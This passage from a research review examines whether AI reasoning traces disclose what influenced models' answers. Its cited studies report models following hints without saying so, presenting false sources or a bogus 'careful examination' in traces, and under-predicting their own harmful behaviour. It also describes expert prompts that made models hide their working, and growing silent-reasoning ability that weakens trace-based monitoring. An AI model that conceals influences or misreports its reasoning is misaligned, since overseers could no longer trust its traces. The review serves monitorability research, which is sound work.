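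With simple hints, every model followed the hints without disclosing them at a rate above the no-hint rate. The excess was 3 points in GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 and 38 points in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points in ten of the eleven models, including GPT-5.5. It was 17 points in Qwen3.5-122B, but that model received a different type of complex hint, so its result isn't directly comparable.

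When the researchers included questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer, the model chose the option encoded in the complex hint about twice as often, while its response to simple hints barely changed. Some of the extra choices were probably guesses that happened to match the hint.

### Little influence to disclose

The omission rate falls when models disclose more, but it also falls when a hint stops working. Most of the models rarely followed the complex hints, so there was little influence to disclose. The fall from 38 points to 5 is therefore weaker support for the popular view than it looks.

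Dhoot and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models were unable to decode the hints or less inclined to act on them once they had to reason. A separate test makes inability less likely, because nearly every model decoded nearly every type of hint when asked to and given room to write. In the main experiment, the models could already answer the questions, so they had little reason to do a side calculation that led to a different answer.

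Claude Opus 4.8 provides better evidence about disclosure because it often followed the complex hints, and it almost always disclosed them. The popular view predicts this result, but it comes from one model.

Even this result depends on what counts as disclosure. For simple hints, an automated judge checked whether the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. For complex hints, it checked whether the trace carried out the calculation. A model could decode a complex hint, get C, return to the chemistry and present C as its own conclusion, and still pass. A trace that presented the answer from a simple hint as the model's own would normally fail. Some of the gap between simple and complex hints may come from this difference in standards.

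### Hints that models could have decoded silently

If models disclose complex hints because they have to write out the decoding, they should disclose them less often when they can decode them silently. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with five types of hint at three levels of difficulty. One type is a short serial task in which the model starts with 3 and three times replaces the current number $x$ with the remainder of $83x + 15$ after division by 97.

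$$3 \rightarrow 70 \rightarrow 5 \rightarrow 42$$

Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C. Another type of hint is a short puzzle, such as "not A, and in an odd position", which also gives C when there are four options.

The researchers measured how much each model needed the trace by comparing its decoding accuracy with written working to its accuracy when it had to answer at once. A model could need a trace to decode a type of hint that another model decoded without one. Most models solved the puzzles immediately, but OLMo 3 32B's accuracy without a trace fell from 83% at the easiest level to 4% at the hardest. Most models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but it improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

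Those products don't have to be calculated in full, because the hint depends only on their remainder after division by 4, which can be found from the last two digits of each number. For 4657 × 3286, 57 leaves a remainder of 1 and 86 leaves 2, so the product leaves 1 × 2 = 2. Models may have used this shortcut, which could explain why longer numbers didn't reduce most models' accuracy.

Whether a model needed its trace to decode a hint did not predict whether it concealed the hint's influence. Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently, and the rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing things out a habit. The disclosure helps people who read traces now, but much of it was not needed to follow the hints, so further training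 could weaken such a habit without making the models less able to follow them.

Training can change disclosure even when task difficulty stays the same. Dhoot and colleagues gave successive versions of OLMo 3 the same 100 questions with the same simple hint. After the model was trained to imitate example answers, it concealed the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint. In its traces, it often described the conflict between the hint and its own working, then adopted the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, concealment rose to 57%, and the model was more likely to rework its solution in the trace until it reached the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not significantly change concealment.

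### Clues that models had to use

METR avoided the problem of ignored hints by making models depend on them. It collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and, for each model, kept those the model failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 hints, which METR calls clues. A model that now gave the right answer had almost certainly used the hint, because it was very unlikely to guess a number such as 4056.

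In one hint, a note from a software project said the expected answer was the length of a line of Latin filler text plus 4002. The model had to count the line's 54 characters and add 4002. METR estimated how likely each model was to find a hint's answer without writing anything. If the probability was 1% or less, it classed the hint as requiring a trace. It also dropped hints that a model couldn't reliably decode even with a trace.

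Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time. METR therefore wrote a prompt that strongly encouraged models to use them, and kept hints that the two Claude models used at least 95% of the time. For Qwen3-235B, it had to accept usage rates of 60% to 70%.

METR examined 21,272 traces from runs with hints that the model needed a trace to decode, and found only three that plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the hint. Even those three are uncertain, because the model may have solved the problem without the hint. This supports the prediction that models write out the steps of long serial tasks in the trace, which here included the steps for decoding the hint that influenced the answer.

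The count uses METR's relaxed standard, which a trace can meet without mentioning the hint. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the hint, traces weren't reliable even for complex hints. A trace could include 54 + 4002 = 4056 without explaining why the model was counting Latin letters in a geometry problem. Needing a calculation makes a model write it down but doesn't make it explain where the calculation came from.

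In METR's tests, expert prompt-writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their working. They got models to hide their use of easy hints, but not the decoding of hard ones. One prompt told the model to speak like a caveman who never thinks and gets his answers from trees and stars. In one trace, the model took the remainder of 56892 after division by 100, got 92, and then described counting stars and stopping at 92. The trace gave a false source for the answer but still showed the arithmetic.

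Although many traces didn't mention the hint, an outside observer could usually tell that the model had used one. METR showed OpenAI's o3 each problem and the trace, but not the original prompt. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a hint and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs without one. It did about as well when the hint was so easy that the model could use it immediately, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation. A hard *question* can therefore help an observer infer an influence that the trace doesn't disclose, but a decision such as rejecting a job applicant has no such derivation to check.

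The detection rates may also be inflated. The runs without hints used easier problems and different prompts, so o3 may have picked up on those differences. Telling models to use the hints also probably made them more likely to disclose that influence than one they had reason to hide.

### Hard questions with easy hints

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which summarizes work by Chen and colleagues, reports that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. The researchers had expected that training a model on complex tasks would make it use its trace more, and so mention the hints it had received. Disclosure rose with further training but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, the harder set.

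On average, traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than traces that disclosed it, which counts against the idea that models leave hints out mainly to be brief.

These results are compatible with METR's because Chen and colleagues used harder questions but kept the hints easy, while METR kept the questions hard and varied how difficult the hints were.

| | Hint states the answer | Hint needs decoding |
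|---|---|---|
| Question the model can answer | Often followed without disclosure, depending on the model | Rarely followed, and usually written out when followed |
| Question the model can't answer | Often used without a mention | Decoding almost always written out |

A harder question doesn't force a model to disclose a hint if the model can use the hint without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks weren't difficult enough to require a trace, and suggests that harder ones might make it impossible for a model to avoid mentioning its true reasoning. But suppose a model can't decide between two mechanisms for a reaction, and a tag in the prompt contains the letter C. Working out the chemistry might take pages, while copying the letter takes no writing. The model can fill those pages with chemistry and still answer C because of the tag, which becomes more useful as the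 question gets harder.

Some of the gap between MMLU and GPQA may come from measurement. On hard questions, models change their answers by chance more often, which lowers the apparent disclosure rate. Suppose models really disclose 40% of the hints that influence them. If chance accounts for 10% of the switched answers on the easy set and 30% on the hard one, the apparent disclosure rates would be

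$$0.9 \times 0.40 = 36\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7 \times 0.40 = 28\%$$

Chen and colleagues corrected for chance by assuming that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. METR points out that a model may have narrowed the choice to two or three, which makes a match by chance more likely than the correction allows for. That would happen most on questions the model partly understands. So the lower disclosure on GPQA is reasonable evidence that hard questions don't increase disclosure, but weaker evidence that they reduce it.

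### Problems beyond the model's ability

The seventh prediction was that models facing tasks beyond their ability would guess and then justify the guess. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, using only problems whose answers are hard to guess. They searched the *correct* solutions for clearly illogical steps that the answer relied on and that the model never acknowledged as flawed. Automated judges flagged candidate steps, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand.

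A problem from the 2024 exam asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, showed that $n = 1$ works. For $n = 2$ it tried $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which give 14. That would require $c^2 = 3.5$, so this attempt fails. The model then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The answer, $n = 1$, is right, but the solution contains no such examination.

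Claude took such shortcuts in 13 of its 69 correct solutions without thinking (19%) and in 5 of 114 with thinking (4%). DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, took them in 3 of 81, and its reasoning model, R1, in 2 of 172. The two Qwen models differed in the same direction. Models that could solve more of the problems took fewer shortcuts, as the prediction implies, but the reasoning models also differed in training, and most of these counts are very small.

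Some shortcuts recur on particular problems. When the researchers ran Claude twice more on each of the 13 problems, it took a shortcut in 17 of the 26 new attempts. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, so looking only at correct solutions misses many shortcuts.

The text of these traces doesn't settle whether they misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If Claude generalised from a single failed example, the trace records its bad reasoning accurately, apart from the claim of careful examination. If it recalled or guessed the answer and then wrote something that resembled a proof, the trace omits what decided the answer.

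Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the stronger models know they are being illogical, because they criticise the same steps in a separate conversation. Claude with thinking turned off called 17 of its 21 shortcut steps clearly illogical, compared with about 7% of its other steps. It can therefore recognise the errors on rereading, but it may not have noticed them while writing.

Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether its written reasoning is a calculation or a justification. Interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is actually about 0.755.

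The tracing showed that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 because the next step was to multiply by 5. Suppressing the internal patterns for 4, for 5 or for the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning trace changed to end at the new one. On a problem the model could do, which required the square root of 0.64, it found the correct root whatever answer the user suggested.

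Contrary to the popular view, the trace in the cosine case was unfaithful even though the task was a serial calculation with written steps and the final answer may have depended on the 0.8. The model could not do the calculation shown in the trace, but it needed only one unwritten division to use the suggestion. The tracing method misses some of the computation, and the researchers chose these prompts expecting to find this kind of behavior, so the case shows that a model can reason backwards like this but not how often it does.

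When no answer was suggested, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. The results with and without a suggested answer both fit the seventh prediction.

### Influences that need no working of their own

As a rule, a model has to write out an influence when using it takes more reasoning than the model can do silently. Even then, the trace may show the reasoning but not its source. Contrary to the popular view, the difficulty of the question doesn't matter much in itself.

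This rule implies that a model could need a trace to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tested this on hard classification tasks. In one, a model had to identify which of ten thyroid conditions a patient had from the patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers kept only cases that met their 1% threshold for needing a trace, so the model couldn't have chosen the diagnosis first and justified it afterwards.

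To measure an attribute's influence, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared the results over large numbers of traces. If $p_1$ is the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute and $p_0$ the share without it, then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses needed the attribute. With 50% correct when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, $R$ is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. The true share could be higher, since sex might also have influenced some diagnoses that the model could have reached without it.

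For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either one. Many traces restated the patient's details at the start, but the researchers didn't count that as disclosure, because a list of everything in the prompt doesn't show which details mattered. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diseases, traces also under-reported the influence of age and sex.

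A patient's sex is ordinary medical information, so a reluctance to admit forbidden causes doesn't easily explain why the model left it out. These omissions look more like those in the stocking study, where shoppers didn't mention something that had affected them but hadn't seemed like a reason.

The researchers also checked whether the attribute affected the answer without changing the trace, perhaps as a last-minute adjustment. They took traces written without the patient's sex, stopped each one where the model's answer had settled, added the sex to the prompt and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come through what the model wrote. Macar and colleagues found that planted hints nudged the written reasoning in a similar way, but here the model couldn't have reached the answer without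 writing.

A trace can therefore omit an influence even when the model needs the trace and the influence acts through it. An attribute like a patient's sex can affect many small steps, such as which laboratory value to discuss first or which diagnosis to rule out, without any of those steps having to be about the attribute. The researchers suggest that traces become reliable only when an influence needs a sustained run of steps devoted mainly to it, as decoding a long calculation does.

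METR similarly warns that traces may not reveal simple influences, such as an applicant's membership of a protected group or a user's opinion, but expects them to reveal behaviour that takes planning. A model can use a name on a résumé without having to work anything out, so making the hiring decision harder does not create a new need to write about the name.

The thyroid study also has limits. Its models had at most 31 billion parameters, and its score assumes that a good trace should mention any attribute that clearly affects the diagnosis. It also didn't include influences that require a long calculation. A direct test would keep one hard judgment fixed and vary only the influence. For example, a model choosing between job applicants could receive the employer's preference either as a plain remark or as a scoring formula it had to work through. If the rule is right, traces should show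 the formula's working far more reliably than they mention the remark, however hard the choice is.

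## Whether models can report how they weighed a decision

In the thyroid study, the patient's sex influenced many diagnoses, but it hardly ever appeared in the traces as a reason. The model may have had no way of detecting this influence, or it may have had the information and not reported it. To separate these explanations, researchers need decisions whose causes they know without asking the model.

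### Weights that the researchers had set

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such decisions by training their causes into the model. They invented 100 decision-makers and gave each one a single kind of choice. For example, one named Macbeth always chose between condos, and one named Thor between refrigerators.

1. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height.
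2. They generated 50 choices per character, always picking the option with the higher weighted sum.
3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these 5,000 choices without ever showing them the weights.
4. They had the trained models make 50 new choices per character, and estimated from these the weights that the models were really using.
5. In separate conversations, they showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, but not which option they preferred.

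The fourth step was necessary because a model might not learn the intended weights exactly. The weights the models used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The table shows how well different reports matched the weights the models used.

| Who gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
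| The same model, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The original models' reports barely correlated with the weights, which confirms this. The models also couldn't infer their weights from their earlier choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

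Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were looking inward. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it could state that fact without examining how it chooses. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the study the most carefully controlled positive result so far but raise the same alternative. They add that anyone who could watch enough of the model's choices could estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Unlike the people in the rental-home study, the models were not compared with an observer who had that much information.

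A further experiment used 100 new characters without any trained weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models had to infer what each character would want. Training on accurate reports about other characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new decisions, but weaker evidence that the models have access to how they weighed those decisions, because the weights were no longer random. Another model might guess that a man once jailed for stealing bread would want a filling cereal, and the study didn't test whether other models could guess as accurately.

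### The reason a model names first

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four models without any special training, each with and without thinking. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that scored low, medium or high on four attributes, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its other choices, and used this to work out which attribute should have contributed most.

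The two matched 61% of the time. Picking one of four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, but that baseline is too low, because a model can name something its chosen option is better at, and often only one or two attributes qualify. If the scores were drawn evenly and the model prefers the option with more advantages, naming one of those advantages at random would match about 59% of the time.

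The 61% also somewhat understates the accuracy of the models' reports. The estimated weights predicted only 80% of the models' choices, and a report is unlikely to match the estimate when the estimate favours the option the model didn't choose. Excluding those cases raises the match rate to at most about 76%. The reports therefore seem to contain some real information about the models' priorities, but less than the 61% initially suggests.

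Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The model and the estimate disagreed in 42% of these cases, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly led. But some reports missed the attribute that had more effect on the choice. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the question and asked again. Removing the attribute the estimate had identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the one the model had named.

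Thinking first improved the match for three of the four models. It lowered the match for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict.

### Descriptions that fit any model

In one case, interpretability researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

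That is how schools teach addition, and the model has read many explanations of it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating those explanations, but learned to do sums through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe its method. Someone who had never looked inside the model would have given the same explanation. The model seems to lack access to how it adds, although this is a single example and nobody tried to train it to describe the two routes.

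Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers to nine tests of model behaviour. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each academic subject. They asked models to predict their own rates, then checked which predictions tracked the actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
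|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |

The last row has an advantage because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. Comparing models one at a time is fairer. When compared this way, a model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

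The readers in the job-application experiment did no better than their observers. The models' self-descriptions seem to come from a general, sometimes accurate picture of how AI assistants behave, which the models could have learned from text.

This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a description of one would fit the others. Models behaved nearly alike on a test of factual knowledge, where about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. But most of the variation was model-specific on two tests of whether AI agents break policies. On those tests, other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own did, or better (0.24 versus 0.11 on one test and 0.21 versus 0.22 on the other). Both tests involve long interactions, and the models were shown only the start of each one, so the behaviour may have been too hard for any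 model to predict.

Models predicted their own behaviour better when they were given their track record, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted it better still (0.28 against 0.19). The larger frontier models weren't detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

When asked about "you", models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. This fits the prediction that models under-report embarrassing causes, although here they were predicting behaviour rather than explaining it. That difference also matters for the main result, because a model could know why it made a particular choice without knowing how often it behaves in a certain way.

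### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model can predict its own behavior better than a different model can, even without introspection, because it resembles itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, accounted for this by comparing nearly identical models, such as two versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

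They tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's own preference can be measured directly from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If the model drew on its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The result was the same when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text.

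The models did well on grammar in both their answers and their probabilities, so they had understood the question. But the two agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, because the question was about English, a model could answer it correctly from the rules of grammar without using its own probabilities, and perhaps should. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models don't use their probabilities when asked about grammar, but weaker evidence that they can't.

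Near twins also complicate one of the best positive results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what.

| Model making the prediction | Predictions that were fully correct |
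|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

The researchers chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. Before training, Qwen said its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases. Since training corrected most of this error, Qwen's earlier denials look more like a failure to report usable information than a lack of it.

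But the trained copy may not have detected the hint's influence. It could have worked out what it would answer without the hint and compared the two answers. Li and colleagues also found that a closely related model can describe a model's internals as well as the model itself can. When they trained models to describe what certain internal patterns in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. The advantage may therefore require only similar internals.

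Another approach is to change a model's internal activity directly and ask whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reported that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes do. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in that case too. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their internal activity.

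### Why the findings conflict

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes mixed evidence on whether models have special access to their own states. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers asked about and how they had trained the models.

| Study | What the model had to report | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights of five listed attributes | On choices, then on reports | Moderately accurate, better after the second round |
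| Li and colleagues | The effect of one explicit hint | On reports | Accurate, and better than another model |
| Freedman and Toni | The most important of four listed attributes | None | Partly accurate |
| Song and colleagues | Which sentence or word is better | None | No better match to its own probabilities than to a near twin's |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in some way | None in the main test | Fits other models about as well |

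Models report how they weighed a decision most accurately when the question names a few visible factors and training has taught them to report such factors, and least accurately when they have to describe habits that show up only across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of the model contains such a habit, so there may be nothing for the model to inspect.

When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting it. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

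The sixth prediction, that models accurately report how they weighed attributes listed in the prompt, is about half right. Before any training on reports, the correlations in the Macbeth and Valjean experiments ranged from 0.40 to 0.54, far below people's 0.80 and 0.86 for rental homes but not far from their 0.57 for films. The comparison is rough because the human figures average each person's own correlation, while the models' figures pool all the characters. Reports became properly accurate only after researchers trained the models to give them. Nothing so far shows that a model can describe the weights it ordinarily gives attributes better than a well-informed observer could.

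### Answering a question and writing a trace

Plunkett and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to report a weight from whether it will mention that weight in a trace. Their question listed five attributes and required a number for each. A model writing a trace has no such list, so it might never mention ceiling height, even if it could say how much that attribute mattered.

A model can also make a statement in its trace true by acting on it. If it writes that price deserves a weight of 0.6 and then uses 0.6 in its sums, the statement is correct partly because the model wrote it. An explanation given afterwards can't affect the choice it explains. In the Macbeth experiment, the models chose by writing a single letter, with no trace, so we can learn little from the results about decisions that a model reasons through in writing.

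A model asked later about a decision may be able to reread the reasons in its trace, but it may not repeat them. One model that left Einstein off a list because of a planted thought admitted that its private "think" section had contained an irrational instruction to avoid him, so it could evidently draw on the trace. Most replies to the extreme reason gave a different reason instead, and where the trace was still in view, a lack of access can't explain this.

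Hao and colleagues also put a similar instruction, to leave out Lincoln, in different places. When it was in the user's message, the model reported that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When it was in the reasoning trace, the model treated leaving him out as its own decision, but still gave an unrelated reason when asked.

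## How much models can now do without written reasoning

If models reliably write out an influence only when they have to, what a trace reveals depends on how much the model can do without writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, describes traces as variables in the model's computation and argues that training shapes these variables only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. A model that can do the same computation internally doesn't need to write them down. Models' no-CoT ability, meaning what they can do when they must answer immediately, has been growing.

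### Silent work measured in minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills. The researchers tailored the prompts to each benchmark and restricted the output format to keep the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered.

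To put such different questions on one scale, they used the time a person typically needs for each, with pen, paper and a calculator but no language model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of question that it gets right half the time. The researchers found it by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate and the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is

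$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At $t = h$ the result is one half, whatever the value of $b$.

Suppose a model gets 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions right. A curve with $h = 3$ and $b = 1$ fits both results, because 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 and 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The model's horizon is therefore three minutes. It still fails a quarter of the one-minute questions, and on this curve it would get 10% of 27-minute questions right, so a model can fail questions shorter than its horizon and answer longer ones correctly.

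GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Ward and colleagues also used a second scale, the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed in any successful attempt out of eight. With no trace, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 3 minutes | 1,500 |
| Forecast for 2028 | 7 minutes | 3,700 |
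| Forecast for 2030 | 25 minutes | 12,000 |

The forecasts assume that the time horizon will keep doubling every 373 days and the token horizon every 437 days. The 95% interval for the time horizon's doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days, and many of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Using only measured human times gave a similar central estimate of 349 days, but an even wider interval, from about half a year to five years. The evidence that models are getting better at working without written reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date in the table.

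The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how much reasoning a model has to do. In the main analysis, the questions that take people more than half an hour came almost entirely from one benchmark, in which models have to spot sabotage in a record of an AI agent's work. People need a long time to read such a record, but a model processes all of it before writing its first token and can then give a verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions of under a minute and on the hour-long ones but poorly on those of about five minutes, so a curve that falls steadily with task length cannot fit its results. Leaving out this benchmark didn't materially change the growth rate, but a three-minute horizon is still an average over tasks that require very different amounts of step-by-step work.

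Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models aren't usually asked for an answer alone and better prompting might improve the results. But some of the questions test factual recall, so the figures could overstate how well models reason silently. The researchers also don't claim that models hide what they could do silently. Some models write out reasoning they don't need, as most of those tested by Dhoot and colleagues did with the hints they were given.

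They suggest that three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. These decisions are mostly judgments. They think three minutes is probably too little for a long-term plan, such as deciding to collude with other copies of itself.

### GPT-6 Astra and an unreleased model

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated that the model had a no-CoT horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics, by far the longest of the GPT models it compared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the evaluation and AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated the figure. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It is a particular problem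 when testing a model without written reasoning, because the model can recall an answer without working it out, however long the question would take a person. AISI also had little time for the evaluation.

Going from three minutes to 30 takes about 3.3 doublings, or more than three years at the rate Ward and colleagues found, yet GPT-5.5 and Astra both came out in 2026. The two figures come from different tests, one of mathematics and one of a broad mixture, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because doubling times for separate subject areas in the earlier study were all between 246 and 387 days. So either ability without written reasoning jumped, or contamination raised the estimate considerably, or both. This is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI doesn't offer Astra to the public with reasoning turned off.

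Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, gives an estimate of 25 minutes for an unreleased OpenAI model, with a range from 15 to 50. The article summarises a post by the LessWrong user draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The range is too wide to tell whether this model can do more than Astra without written reasoning.

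According to Barlark, Claude models were harder to include because they sometimes reasoned in writing when they weren't supposed to. The analysis dropped any Claude model that did so on more than 10% of questions, and counted the remaining Claude models' lapses as wrong answers. This avoids mistaking written reasoning for a direct answer, an error Ariel and colleagues warned about, but it makes those models look somewhat weaker than they are.

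AISI has also seen the problem outside Astra's mathematics. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models.

### Better prediction of the next word

Before developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, they train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, then over $N$ tokens

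$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. If those probabilities rose to one half, its perplexity would fall to 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As a start, he published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

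*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, tested on material from OpenAI's own codebase. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by roughly 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. With only 13 models in all, the steeper line can't rest on many. A model trained on more code could also improve on this test without improving as much at, say, reading medical records.

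Better prediction helps a model work without writing out its steps because text is full of places where the next word depends on a calculation or an inference that the author didn't write down. Suppose a file of code defines a function that adds up a list, and a later line checks that the total of 3, 4 and 5 equals some number. To give 12 a high probability, the model has to do the addition before it writes the next token. Training a model to predict such words trains it to do the missing steps internally.

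OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity improved reasoning without a trace, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. draganover found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how well the finished models perform without a chain of thought. Barlark mentions a check on 25 open-weight models, which helps because one company's figures might only show that its models improve in every way over time.

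The correlation doesn't establish that lower perplexity causes better silent reasoning, since model size, training data and computing power affect both. But it may be enough for forecasting. Ward and colleagues fitted their yearly doubling mostly to models from before February 2026, when the perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall faster. If silent ability keeps tracking perplexity, their forecast for 2030 is too low.

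### Repeating layers before writing

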